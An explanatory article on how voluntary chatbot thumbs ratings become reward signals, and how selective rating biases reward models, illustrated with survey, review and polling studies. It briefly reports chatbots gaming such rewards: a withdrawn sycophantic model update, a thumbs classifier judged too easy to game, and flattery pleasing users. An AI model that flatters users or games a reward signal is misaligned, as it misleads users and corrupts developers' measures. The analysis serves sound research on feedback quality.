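# Biases in voluntary user ratings as a reward signal for language models

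## How does a click on a thumb become a training signal?

Most chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. When a user chooses to press one, the company stores the click together with the conversation. Thumbs data are voluntary ratings like these, usually a thumb up or down. Companies use them to train new versions of the chatbot and to decide which version to release.

Survey researchers have long experience with volunteered answers and distrust them. A researcher who sends out an optional questionnaire learns only about the people who fill it in, and only what they choose to write. Thumb ratings have the same two weaknesses, but developers also use the ratings to train a language model.

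A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. That training alone does not produce a helpful assistant, so developers add further stages, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the basic steps. Developers first train a model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human judgments of its answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Finally, they use the chatbot to generate many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Thumbs data can supply the human judgments used to train the reward model.

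### From the click to the score

If a user presses thumbs-up under the fourth answer in a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a Claude user rates an answer, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years, along with the user's style preferences and model settings. For business customers, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback and does not combine it with the user's other chats. This protects privacy, but it also means that an analyst with only these records cannot tell a user who presses thumbs-up on everything from one who has done it once.

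The next step is a user-signal reward model, a reward model that learns from ordinary users' reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta built several of these for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained a separate classifier for most signals: a thumb up, a thumb down, a heart, a written comment, a further message within ten minutes. Each classifier takes in the character's instructions, the conversation so far and one answer, and puts out a single number u. The logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) turns that number into a probability between 0 and 1. During training the classifier sees whether the signal occurred (s = 1) or not (s = 0) and pays a penalty of

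−[s log σ(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u))],

which is small when the prediction was close and grows without limit when it was confident and wrong. With enough examples the output approaches the frequency with which users gave that signal to answers of that sort.

Clicks are rare, which complicates training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained another Meta chatbot on heart reactions and found a heart on about 0.1% of messages. They assembled a million examples, 10% of which had a heart. Raising the share of hearts this way multiplies the odds of a heart by roughly 110, so the classifier's output no longer matches the real chance of receiving one, although its ranking of answers should not change.

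Developers then train the chatbot to earn higher scores from the reward model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. No user reads these responses during training, so the reward model predicts what a user would have clicked.

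Developers usually hold the process back with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In a common form, the chatbot maximises

r(x, a) − β log[π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)],

where r is the reward model's score for answer a in conversation x, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and the starting model give to that answer, and β sets how strongly the penalty pulls. Thumbs are also seldom the only reward. OpenAI combines several signals with different weights, and it had added one from thumbs data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

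Nie and colleagues used the same score more cautiously. They took their main reward from paid annotators and kept the thumbs-up classifier out of reinforcement learning because they judged it too easy to game. They used the classifier to help rank candidate answers. A model writes several answers to each prompt, and the highest-ranked one is added to the next chatbot's training examples if it clears a fixed threshold. How to use such signals well in reinforcement learning remains, they write, "an open research question".

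### The same clicks as a vote

Before a release, companies run an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or the new version and compare the results. OpenAI says the measures it compares include thumbs feedback, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Han and colleagues recorded a 1 for each prompt whose answer received a heart and a 0 for every other prompt, then took the average for each group in the test.

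With rates this low, even a very large test can miss small changes. At a base rate of 0.1% and a million prompts in each arm, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.009 percentage points, so a true change of less than about 9% of the base rate can easily go undetected. Even that margin is too narrow, because it treats every prompt as an independent draw, while one enthusiastic user may send fifty prompts and put a heart on each reply.

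Clicks can thus be used twice, first as a reward in training and then in the test that helps decide whether the trained model ships. If clicks favour some quality unrelated to good answers, training will strengthen that quality and the trained model will score better in the test because of it. Random assignment makes the two groups of users comparable, but it doesn't ensure that their clicks measure what the developer wants to measure.

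### Volunteers and paid annotators

RLHF was developed with hired raters rather than volunteers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors had done well on a screening test, received written instructions, and could ask questions in a chat room. For each of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked four to nine answers. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs of answers, and the reward model learned from all the pairs for a prompt together.

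Who selects the answers to be rated matters most for the statistics. OpenAI selected the answers that the contractors judged. The contractors could skip a prompt whose task was very unclear, so coverage was not perfect, but their mood or their opinion of an answer had little effect on whether they judged it. With thumbs data, the user decides after each answer whether to rate it.

Annotators judge replies to questions they did not ask. Ouyang and colleagues concede that a labeler reading only the prompt may misjudge what its author wanted. Their training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Han and colleagues add that an annotator who follows a researcher's guidelines expresses the researcher's idea of a good answer, while the people who use the product may want something else. Users know what they wanted, but they are also the people flattery would please. Lambert mentions,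 as an open question inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the reply.

The two sources also tend to differ in form. Annotators mostly compare answers, while a thumb rates one answer alone. For comparisons, the usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)).

A comparison between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. If the question was easy or the judge is generous, both scores rise by the same amount and the difference doesn't change. A single rating instead follows σ(u(x, a)), so anything that makes people click more in conversation x affects u directly. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative labels varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a classifier could do well by recognising the use and ignoring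 the quality of the answer. However, a preference for a over b doesn't show whether both were useless, while a thumb down at least records that something went wrong.

A chatbot can be trained on single ratings without a reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that adjusts the chatbot directly, making answers labelled "desirable" more probable relative to a reference model and answers labelled "undesirable" less probable. Separate weights for the two labels compensate when one is much more common. The method matched or beat a leading pairwise method on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. However, the labels came from splitting existing comparisons into single labelled answers, not from volunteers' clicks, so the result has little bearing on the biases of thumbs data.

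*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) builds on KTO for a different type of language model. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook still describes rankings as the common choice for training and lists KTO among the options that developers have pursued less. It also lists thumbs buttons among the most common ways to collect feedback on released models. Lambert notes that whether a company trains on its users' preferences or only uses them for evaluation depends on the application.

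### Three ways to turn clicks into labels

As before, let x be the conversation and a the answer. Let Y = 1 if the user was satisfied with the answer and Y = 0 if not. Let R = 1 if the user rated the answer and R = 0 if not. The rating F is 1 for a thumbs up and 0 for a thumbs down, and it exists only when R = 1.

The developer would like to know P(Y = 1 | x, a), the chance that this answer satisfies the person who asked. The company's logs contain R for every answer and F for a small fraction of them. They never contain Y. (Even Y is not quite the goal. A user can leave perfectly satisfied with a wrong answer.)

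One way to make labels is to treat a thumbs up as positive and a thumbs down as negative, and discard unrated answers. The reward model then estimates P(F = 1 | R = 1, x, a), the share of thumbs up among users who rated answer a to prompt x.

Another is to set thumbs up against everything else, so that silence counts as a zero. Both Meta teams built their classifiers like this, with a 1 where the reaction occurred and a 0 where it did not. Han and colleagues at first define 0 as negative feedback, but in the data they trained on, a 0 means the absence of a heart, and at their rates that covers 999 messages in a thousand. Such a model estimates a product:

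P(R = 1 | x, a) × P(F = 1 | R = 1, x, a).

The first factor is the average rating propensity. A rating propensity is the probability that a given user who is shown a given answer will rate it at all. An answer can therefore earn a high score because people like it or because people tend to rate answers of that kind.

The A/B test uses a third construction, which computes one average rate for each model version and doesn't label single answers. If the average covers all answers, as in the calculation by Han and colleagues, it contains the same product. If it covers only rated answers, the propensity no longer multiplies the result but still determines whose ratings are included.

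The choice can reverse the conclusion. In the following invented example, users rate honestly, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate, but users rate stories three times as often as recipes.

| | Recipes | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Satisfied users | 90% | 60% |
| Answers rated | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Thumbs up | 900 | 1,800 |
| Thumbs down | 100 | 1,200 |
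| Thumbs up among rated answers | 90% | 60% |
| Thumbs up among all answers | 0.9% | 1.8% |

In this example, comparing thumbs up with thumbs down gives the correct result. Comparing thumbs up with everything else, including no rating, makes stories look twice as good as recipes, and training on that score would reward a chatbot for drifting towards storytelling wherever a prompt leaves room for it. However, the example favours the first method because it assumes that dissatisfied users click as readily as satisfied ones. If most dissatisfied users close the window instead, thumbs up will dominate among the rated answers whatever their quality, and the unrated answers that the first method discards would have been informative.

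### Who answers, and what they say

Survey researchers split the error in a result like this into two parts. For a given conversation and answer, the gap between the share of thumbs up and the share of satisfied users is exactly

P(F = 1 | R = 1) − P(Y = 1) = [P(Y = 1 | R = 1) − P(Y = 1)] + [P(F = 1 | R = 1) − P(Y = 1 | R = 1)].

The first bracket is selection error, the difference in satisfaction between the people who rated and everyone who saw the answer. It comes from selective nonresponse, which means that people who don't rate differ systematically from those who do. The second bracket is measurement error, the gap between what raters report and what the rating is meant to measure. A user who presses thumbs-up out of politeness adds to this error.

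Selection error and measurement error can partly cancel. Suppose 80% of all users were satisfied, but only 60% of those who rated were, and 70% of the raters pressed thumbs-up. Selection error lowers the figure by 20 points and measurement error raises it by 10. The developer sees 70%, 10 points below the true rate, and cannot know that the selection error alone is twice that size. Correcting only the measurement error would make the estimate worse, because it would fall to 60%.

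How much can be done about selection depends on why the ratings are missing. They are missing at random if, once the analyst takes into account everything observable, such as the topic, satisfaction makes no further difference to who rates:

P(R = 1 | Y, x, a) = P(R = 1 | x, a).

The name "missing at random" is misleading because the gaps can follow a pattern. In an example from *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a weighing scale fails to give a reading more often on a soft surface than on a hard one. Anyone who knows which surface the scale was on can compare readings from the same surface, provided that the failures on each surface are unrelated to the weight. Similarly, in the table above, people rate stories more often than recipes, but within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate.

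Ratings are missing not at random if satisfaction still affects who rates after the analyst has accounted for everything observed. For example, if users click thumbs-down when an answer annoys them and click nothing when it is fine, the satisfied users' ratings are missing because those users were satisfied. An analyst can't tell from click logs alone whether ratings are missing not at random, because that would require knowing how satisfied the users who didn't rate were.

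## Which users rate, and which answers get rated?

Users leave almost all chatbot answers unrated. On Meta AI, a user has to press and hold a message to leave a heart, and Han and colleagues found hearts on about 0.1% of messages. Thumbs buttons take less effort, but people seldom press those either. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google built for its own developers, using a random sample of 372 people who had each made more than ten requests in nine weeks. These developers sent about 36,000 prompts in about 6,300 conversations and rated about 200 of the answers (0.6%), in about 120 of the conversations (2%).

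That is roughly one rating for every two people in nine weeks. The ratings were also clustered, with 200 clicks falling in about 120 conversations. If developers had clicked at random, 200 clicks would have fallen in nearly 200 different conversations of average length. Someone who has rated one answer is apparently much more likely to rate another soon afterwards, so 200 ratings give a developer less information than 200 independent opinions would.

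A low rating rate does little harm if users click at random, because even 0.6% of a popular chatbot's traffic would be an excellent sample. But people have reasons for clicking, and those reasons can bias the sample.

### Why people click

Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate to a lack of motivation, since rating an answer interrupts a developer's work. Developers with no strong opinion have the least reason to do that. To detect opinions without asking for them, they had a language model label the sentiment of each follow-up prompt, assuming that it was a reaction to the previous answer. The model labeled about 8% of all prompts positive or negative, including "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!" Developers had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 32 of the answers that drew such prompts, or about 1.1%, compared with about 0.5% of all other answers.

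Users were about twice as likely to leave a rating when they showed some feeling. This comparison is based on few cases, and the sentiment labels matched human judgment only three times in four. Still, it suggests that the ratings are missing not at random.

Which answers get rated also depends on the topic. On Meta AI, hearts cluster in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. In an experiment reported in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004) sent surveys on several subjects to groups with a likely stake in one of them, such as teachers for a survey about schools. People were more willing to take part when the subject was likely to interest them.

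Comparing answers within each topic would not remove this effect entirely, because interest also varies among people who ask about the same thing. For example, users who write poetry themselves may be more likely than others to rate a poem they requested, and may also judge it more harshly. The log may contain nothing that identifies these users.

It is also difficult to tell whether a topic gets high ratings because it is answered well or because it attracts generous raters. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found that "Asking" messages, in which people seek information or advice, received better direct feedback from users. According to a passage National Review quotes from the paper, these messages also scored higher on a classifier that measures user satisfaction. This agreement makes it less likely that the higher ratings were due only to who chose to rate.

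Ratings also depend on when in the conversation a message appears. Han and colleagues report that users often give a heart as they end a conversation. In their training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart as the average message. The user may be thanking the chatbot for the whole conversation, but the reward model learns to associate the heart with the farewell. Refusals rarely receive hearts, even when the chatbot was right to refuse.

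Frustrated users have more opportunities to rate answers because their conversations are longer. In the Google data, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. Even if dissatisfied users were no more likely than others to rate a given answer, they would still supply more ratings per conversation.

Unhappy users may also stop rating a chatbot because they stop using it. Han and colleagues compared the reactions that new Meta AI users gave on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. They controlled for several other differences, including how much people used the chatbot on the first day. A rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, while an equal increase in the rate of thumbs down was associated with 7% lower odds. Nam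 and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.15) between how positive developers' prompts were in one four-week period and whether the developers returned in the next. Neither result shows that bad answers drove people away. But if people who dislike a chatbot leave sooner, its later ratings come increasingly from people who like it.

Some users have a privacy reason not to rate answers. If a user gives a ChatGPT answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic ordinarily trains on chats from Claude's consumer versions only if the user has agreed to it or the chat was flagged for safety review, but it may also train on a conversation that the user rates. A person who knows this might rate a recipe but not a conversation about an illness or an employer's unpublished plans.

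Some users do rate sensitive conversations, and Claude's thumbs data include many about mental health and personal relationships. Analysts can't tell from the logs how many similar conversations users left unrated to protect their privacy. They could correct for how sensitive the topic is, but two people with the same medical question may differ in how much they mind sharing it, and the more worried one may also be less satisfied with the answer.

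### Praise or complaints?

People who rate Claude mostly approve. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how AI assistants may weaken their users' judgment, sampled more than 560,000 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% had a thumbs up. The monthly share rose by about eleven points from its lowest month to its highest:

| Month | Thumbs up | Month | Thumbs up |
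|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | 75.7% | May 2025 | 81.5% |
| Nov 2024 | 73.4% | Jun 2025 | 82.3% |
| Dec 2024 | 72.8% | Jul 2025 | 83.7% |
| Jan 2025 | 77.1% | Aug 2025 | 83.5% |
| Feb 2025 | 79.4% | Sep 2025 | 81.2% |
| Mar 2025 | 80.8% | Oct 2025 | 83.7% |
| Apr 2025 | 81.7% | Nov 2025 (part) | 83.6% |

Each full month's sample contains nearly 43,000 interactions. If the ratings are independent, the margin of error is about 0.4 points, which is too small for chance to explain the rise. But Sharma and colleagues drew the same number of interactions from each full month, so the sample doesn't show whether users were rating more or less often.

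Claude received about 2.7 thumbs up for each thumbs down in December 2024 and about 5.1 by July 2025. Better answers could have produced the increase, but so could a change in who clicked. If dissatisfied users had become half as willing to click, the ratio would have risen about as much even if the answers had not improved. The mix of conversations also changed, with a smaller share about software development and larger shares in several more personal areas. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, users may send less feedback about basic failures, which leaves other kinds of conversation over-represented among the ratings.

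If 80% of ratings are positive, we also can't tell whether praise or complaints are over-represented, because the share of all users who were satisfied could be 65% or 90%. Sharma and colleagues warn that raters are a self-selected group who may differ systematically from other users. They add that people may be more likely to rate notably helpful or notably bad answers, which would make both extremes too common in the data.

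The direction may depend on what the user gains from responding. In the prompts that Google's developers typed, negative sentiment was about seven times as common as positive. Nam and colleagues offer a simple explanation: a user often has to complain or clarify to get a better answer, whereas praise is rarely necessary. Pressing thumbs-down doesn't explain what to fix, so a dissatisfied person may well type a correction and skip the button. Hearts go further, since the user has no matching way to object. A developer who counted hearts would see only approval, and one who read follow-up prompts would see mostly complaints, even if both were looking at the same conversations. (Claude's consumers and Google's developers are very different people, so the contrast between their figures isn't a clean test of this.)

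Some comparisons may still be useful despite selection. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied how Americans used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. They drew about 100,000 conversations at random and another 100,000 from those with at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because they feared strong selection, they based most of their analysis on the random set and used the rated set only for its feedback. They also had a language model judge whether Copilot had completed the user's task, which they could do even without a user rating.

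Across kinds of work, such as writing commercial material or programming, the share of thumbs up had a correlation above 0.75 with the completion rate, which came from an automated judge that didn't depend on volunteers. Both measures were lower when Copilot created images or analysed data. User ratings and the judge therefore ranked broad activities in much the same order. However, the correlation can't show whether the overall share of thumbs up is right, because adding ten points to every activity's share would leave the correlation unchanged. The automated judge is also a weak standard, because in a check on a different set of chats it agreed with people about as poorly as they agreed with one another.

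### What reviews leave out

Online reviews use a finer scale than thumbs up or down, so they can show a shortage of moderate opinions. In *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (2006), Hu, Pavlou and Zhang found that the ratings of many Amazon products form two peaks. When they had a group of people rate a product in an experiment, the ratings formed a single peak. In *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (2009), they compared the typical shape to a J, with many five-star reviews, fewer one-star reviews and few in between. They attributed this shape to two kinds of selection. People mostly buy things they expect to like, which removes many low ratings, and buyers with moderate opinions seldom write reviews.

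The pattern extends beyond Amazon. In *The Polarity of Online Reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that most platforms had mainly extreme ratings. The tendency was weaker where people reviewed products more often. That makes sense, because someone who reviews nearly everything will also review merely adequate products. For chatbots, this suggests that a rating from someone who rarely rates is more likely to reflect a strong reaction than a rating from someone who rates every answer. Developers can use this only if their records still link each person's ratings.

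Thumbs data cannot show a J-shaped distribution, because users have no option between thumbs up and thumbs down. If users with moderate opinions don't click, the data look the same as if those users didn't exist. The four-to-one majority for thumbs up on Claude could come from mostly delighted users, or from users who mostly found the answer acceptable and didn't rate it.

### Rating songs at random

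Finding out what people think of the things they don't rate requires asking them. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) surveyed listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service, in August and September 2006. Each participant rated ten songs chosen at random from a fixed set of 1,000, using the service's usual five-point scale, and could play a thirty-second clip of each. The researchers compared these ratings with those the same people had already chosen to give to songs in the set. The survey had 35,786 participants, and the main comparison covers 5,400 who had rated at least ten songs before.

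Ratings of four and five were many times rarer for the random songs. For each song, Marlin and colleagues measured the gap between the two sets of ratings with the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σᵥ [P(v) log₂(P(v)/Q(v)) + Q(v) log₂(Q(v)/P(v))],

where P(v) is the share of rating v when researchers picked the song and Q(v) is its share when users chose to rate it. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. For half of the songs it was larger than about 0.87 bits. On a scale with only two options, a gap of that size separates a song with 69% thumbs up from one with 31%.

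In about 1,700 cases, the same person had rated the same song both in the study and on the radio, and the two ratings agreed well. There is therefore little sign that people were stricter in the study. The agreement suggests selection error rather than measurement error, meaning that the songs people had chosen to rate were not a fair sample of music.

In *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024) looked at 2,361 of these listeners who had rated at least 20 songs of their own choice. For the songs they chose, one star was the most common rating and five stars the second most common. For the random songs, each higher rating was rarer than the one below it, and high ratings were very rare. One star was the most common rating in both cases, so the clearest distortion in the voluntary ratings was the larger share of high ratings.

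Part of this extra praise came from what people had heard. LaunchCast listeners could influence what their station played by rating songs, so they heard more music they liked and had more of it to rate. A difference between the two sets of ratings therefore doesn't prove that listeners preferred to rate songs they loved. Marlin and colleagues also acknowledge that, in principle, a richer model of listeners' tastes could make the ratings missing at random. But they had asked participants directly how often they rated a song, depending on how much they liked it:

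| Share of listeners who say they rate such a song | Hate it | Don't like it | Neutral | Like it | Love it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very often | 78% | 64% | 37% | 73% | 94% |
| Never or very infrequently | 8% | 9% | 12% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

These answers are about songs that people had already heard, so they separate the decision to rate a song from the decision to listen to it. Listeners said they rated songs least often when they felt neutral about them, and somewhat more often when they loved a song than when they hated it. Asked separately, about 65% said that their preferences affected whether they rated a song. If they were right, the ratings were missing not at random.

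The study still has limits as a guide to chatbots. The participants volunteered by clicking a link, and the 5,400 in the main analysis had rated songs before, so it leaves out people who never rate anything. Participants also described their habits from memory. And listeners had a reason to rate songs they hated, because a LaunchCast rating could influence what the station played them next. People who dislike a chatbot's answer may not have a similar reason to rate it.

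The effect of listeners' control over their music applies only partly to ratings of language model answers. Yahoo wanted to predict how people would rate songs they had never heard, so both the choice of music and the decision to rate could skew its predictions. A company that only wants to know how satisfied its users are with the answers they received doesn't need to correct for what they chose to ask. If it trains a reward model on the ratings, its problem is closer to Yahoo's, because the model has to score new answers that no user has seen.

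## How far can selective rating mislead a reward model?

Suppose that 80% of users are satisfied with a chatbot's answers, that satisfied users rate 1% of the answers they receive, and that dissatisfied users rate 5%. Suppose too that everyone who rates is honest, so that selection is the only source of error. If 100,000 users each receive one answer, the developer gets 800 thumbs up from the 80,000 satisfied users and 1,000 thumbs down from the 20,000 dissatisfied ones. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, even though 80% of users are satisfied.

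### The error in an average

A short formula gives the size of this error. The average among rated answers is E(RY)/E(R), because multiplying by R removes every unrated answer. Subtracting the true average gives

E(Y | R = 1) − E(Y) = [E(RY) − E(R)E(Y)] / E(R) = Cov(R, Y) / E(R).

The covariance is positive if satisfied users rate more readily than dissatisfied ones, negative if less readily, and zero if satisfaction makes no difference. In the example, users rate 1.8% of all answers, and 0.8% of all answers get a rating from a satisfied user. The covariance is therefore 0.008 − 0.018 × 0.8 = −0.0064. Dividing by 0.018 gives −0.36, so the thumbs-up share is 36 percentage points too low.

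Because the formula divides by the rating rate, a low rate may seem bound to produce a large error. But the covariance shrinks along with the rate. If p is the share of satisfied users, and dissatisfied users rate k times as often as satisfied ones, the thumbs-up share is

p / [p + k(1 − p)],

which doesn't depend on the overall rating rate. A company could make its buttons so prominent that satisfied users rated 10% of answers and dissatisfied users 50%, and the share would still be 44%.

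Survey research shows the same thing in practice. According to a National Academies report, Groves and Peytcheva compiled 59 specialized studies of nonresponse in 2008 and found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. If the two rose and fell together, according to the report, researchers could reduce bias simply by working harder to get responses. So a rating rate of 0.6% or 0.1% isn't in itself evidence of bias. A high rate does limit the error, which can't exceed the share of answers left unrated. If users rated 90% of answers, the average could be wrong by at most ten percentage points.

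Solving the same formula for p shows how much the share of satisfactory answers implied by Claude's 80% thumbs-up share depends on k. If dissatisfied users were twice as likely to rate as satisfied ones, 89% of the answers were satisfactory, compared with 67% if they were half as likely.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated selective rating with about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored. They counted scores of seven or more out of ten as satisfactory, so the true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%. The simulated users rated honestly, but dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate, depending on the topic. Only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive. Raising the limit from ten times to thirty increased the error to 43 points, while the error was 2.5 points when only the topic affected who rated.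 The simulation shows how large the error could get, but not its direction on a real chatbot, because Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that dissatisfied users rate more.

### Why more ratings don't help

In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the statistician Meng (2018) rewrote the bias formula to separate the quality of data from their quantity. A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of answers that users rated. Substituting these gives

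rated average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ,

where ρ is the correlation between R and Y across all answers, rated or not, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 in the example. The correlation is about −0.12, the middle term is about 7.4, and the product is again −0.36.

When so few users rate, the correlation can't be very strong, so −0.12 is less weak than it sounds. With 80% of users satisfied and 1.8% of answers rated, the lowest possible value is −0.27, which occurs if only dissatisfied users rate. If the rated answers were a random sample, ρ would typically be around 1/√N in size, where N is the total number of answers, rated or not. For a chatbot that gives 100 million answers, that is 0.0001.

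Meng measures the damage by an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen answers that would give an equally accurate average. Setting the squared bias equal to the variance of a random sample gives approximately

n_eff = f / [(1 − f)ρ²].

In the example, this is about 1.3. A developer would do almost as well by asking one randomly chosen user and reporting 0% or 100% satisfaction, depending on the answer. The table shows the effect of milder selection, still assuming that 80% of users are satisfied and that the company has an unlimited supply of ratings.

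| How often dissatisfied users rate, compared with satisfied users | Thumbs-up share | Error in points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as often | 88.9% | +8.9 | 20 |
| 1.1 times as often | 78.4% | −1.6 | 650 |
| 1.5 times as often | 72.7% | −7.3 | 30 |
| Twice as often | 66.7% | −13.3 | 9 |
| Five times as often | 44.4% | −35.6 | 1.3 |

Collecting more ratings only makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 18,000 ratings, the developer in the example would report 44% with a margin of error of 0.7 points. With 1.8 million, the developer would still report around 44%, but with a margin of 0.07 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Pollsters often report their own effective sample size, but *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that the usual version accounts only for the extra variance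 from uneven weights, not for any remaining selection bias.

Meng's main example was the 2016 US presidential election, in which a large survey understated support for Donald Trump. The correlation between supporting Trump and reporting it was only about −0.005, yet answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have been no more accurate than a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 2024. The poll's errors were within the expected range in small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, but the errors for Trump exceeded ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

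Meng could calculate ρ because the election revealed the true result. He couldn't have calculated it from the sample alone, which contained only people who responded. A chatbot company knows slightly more, because its logs also contain the unrated answers and it can calculate f exactly, but it still doesn't know ρ.

### A survey of 250,000 people

COVID-19 vaccination was another rare case in which statisticians could check large surveys against an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the number of adults who had received a first dose. One survey recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. In April 2021 its effective sample size was below ten, meaning its estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people, and by May it overestimated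 uptake by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos poll had only about 1,000 responses per round but was off by 4.2 points, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the official figure in ten of eleven rounds.

The small poll did better because Ipsos had recruited its panel by mail from a random list of addresses and given internet access to members who had none at home. Small size alone does not make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, with a median error of 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination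 data* found that a survey in India with a median of 25,000 responses had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for one with 2,700.

Some of the American error may not have come from selection. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, point out in *Big data, big problems* that the surveys asked different questions. The two large surveys asked people whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, and let them answer that they had been vaccinated themselves or that a relative had. An unvaccinated person who was embarrassed to say no could truthfully say yes if they knew someone who was vaccinated. Meng's formula measures selection only if people's recorded answers are correct, so a developer who calculates an effective sample size from the total error can't tell from it whether to fix the sample or the question.

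Reinhart and Tibshirani's main objection was that they had designed the survey to compare places and track changes, not to estimate a national average. They calculated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did would take a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. So the same survey could be as accurate as a random sample of thousands when ranking states, but only as accurate as one of fewer than ten people when estimating the national average. Bradley and colleagues had found that its state rankings agreed poorly with the official ones in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) but much better in May (0.78). By then the differences between states had become large enough to show up despite the bias.

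Bradley and colleagues also objected that the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Reinhart and Tibshirani replied that a survey can do this even if nobody's willingness to respond changes. Chatbot ratings can exaggerate trends in the same way. If dissatisfied users always rate five times as often as satisfied ones, and satisfaction rises from 80% to 85%, the thumbs-up share rises from 44% to 53%. The developer correctly sees an improvement, but it looks nearly twice as large as it is.

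This dispute matters for reward models because training depends mainly on which answers score higher than others. A reward model could be badly wrong about average satisfaction and still train the chatbot well if the bias affects all answers equally.

### When the bias becomes part of the reward

Let e₁(x, a) be the probability that a satisfied user rates answer a in conversation x, and e₀(x, a) the probability that a dissatisfied user does. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that someone who rated the answer was satisfied:

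P(Y = 1 | R = 1, x, a) / P(Y = 0 | R = 1, x, a) = [P(Y = 1 | x, a) / P(Y = 0 | x, a)] × [e₁(x, a) / e₀(x, a)].

If users rate honestly, the left side is also the odds of a thumbs up among rated answers. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds of thumbs up = log-odds of satisfaction + log[e₁(x, a) / e₀(x, a)].

A reward model trained only on rated answers estimates the left side. In the opening example, the log-odds of satisfaction are log 4 = 1.39, and the last term is log(1/5) = −1.61. They add up to −0.22, which corresponds to a thumbs-up share of 44%.

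If the ratio e₁/e₀ is the same for every answer, all scores shift by the same amount, so their ranking and the distance between any two of them stay the same. In regression terms, only the intercept changes.

Epidemiologists have relied on this fact for decades. To study a rare disease, they often recruit one group of people with the disease and one without, which makes the disease far more common in the study than in the population. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can still estimate odds ratios with ordinary logistic regression, as if they had followed healthy people to see who fell ill. For the same reason, Han and colleagues could raise the share of hearts in their training data without changing the ranking of answers.

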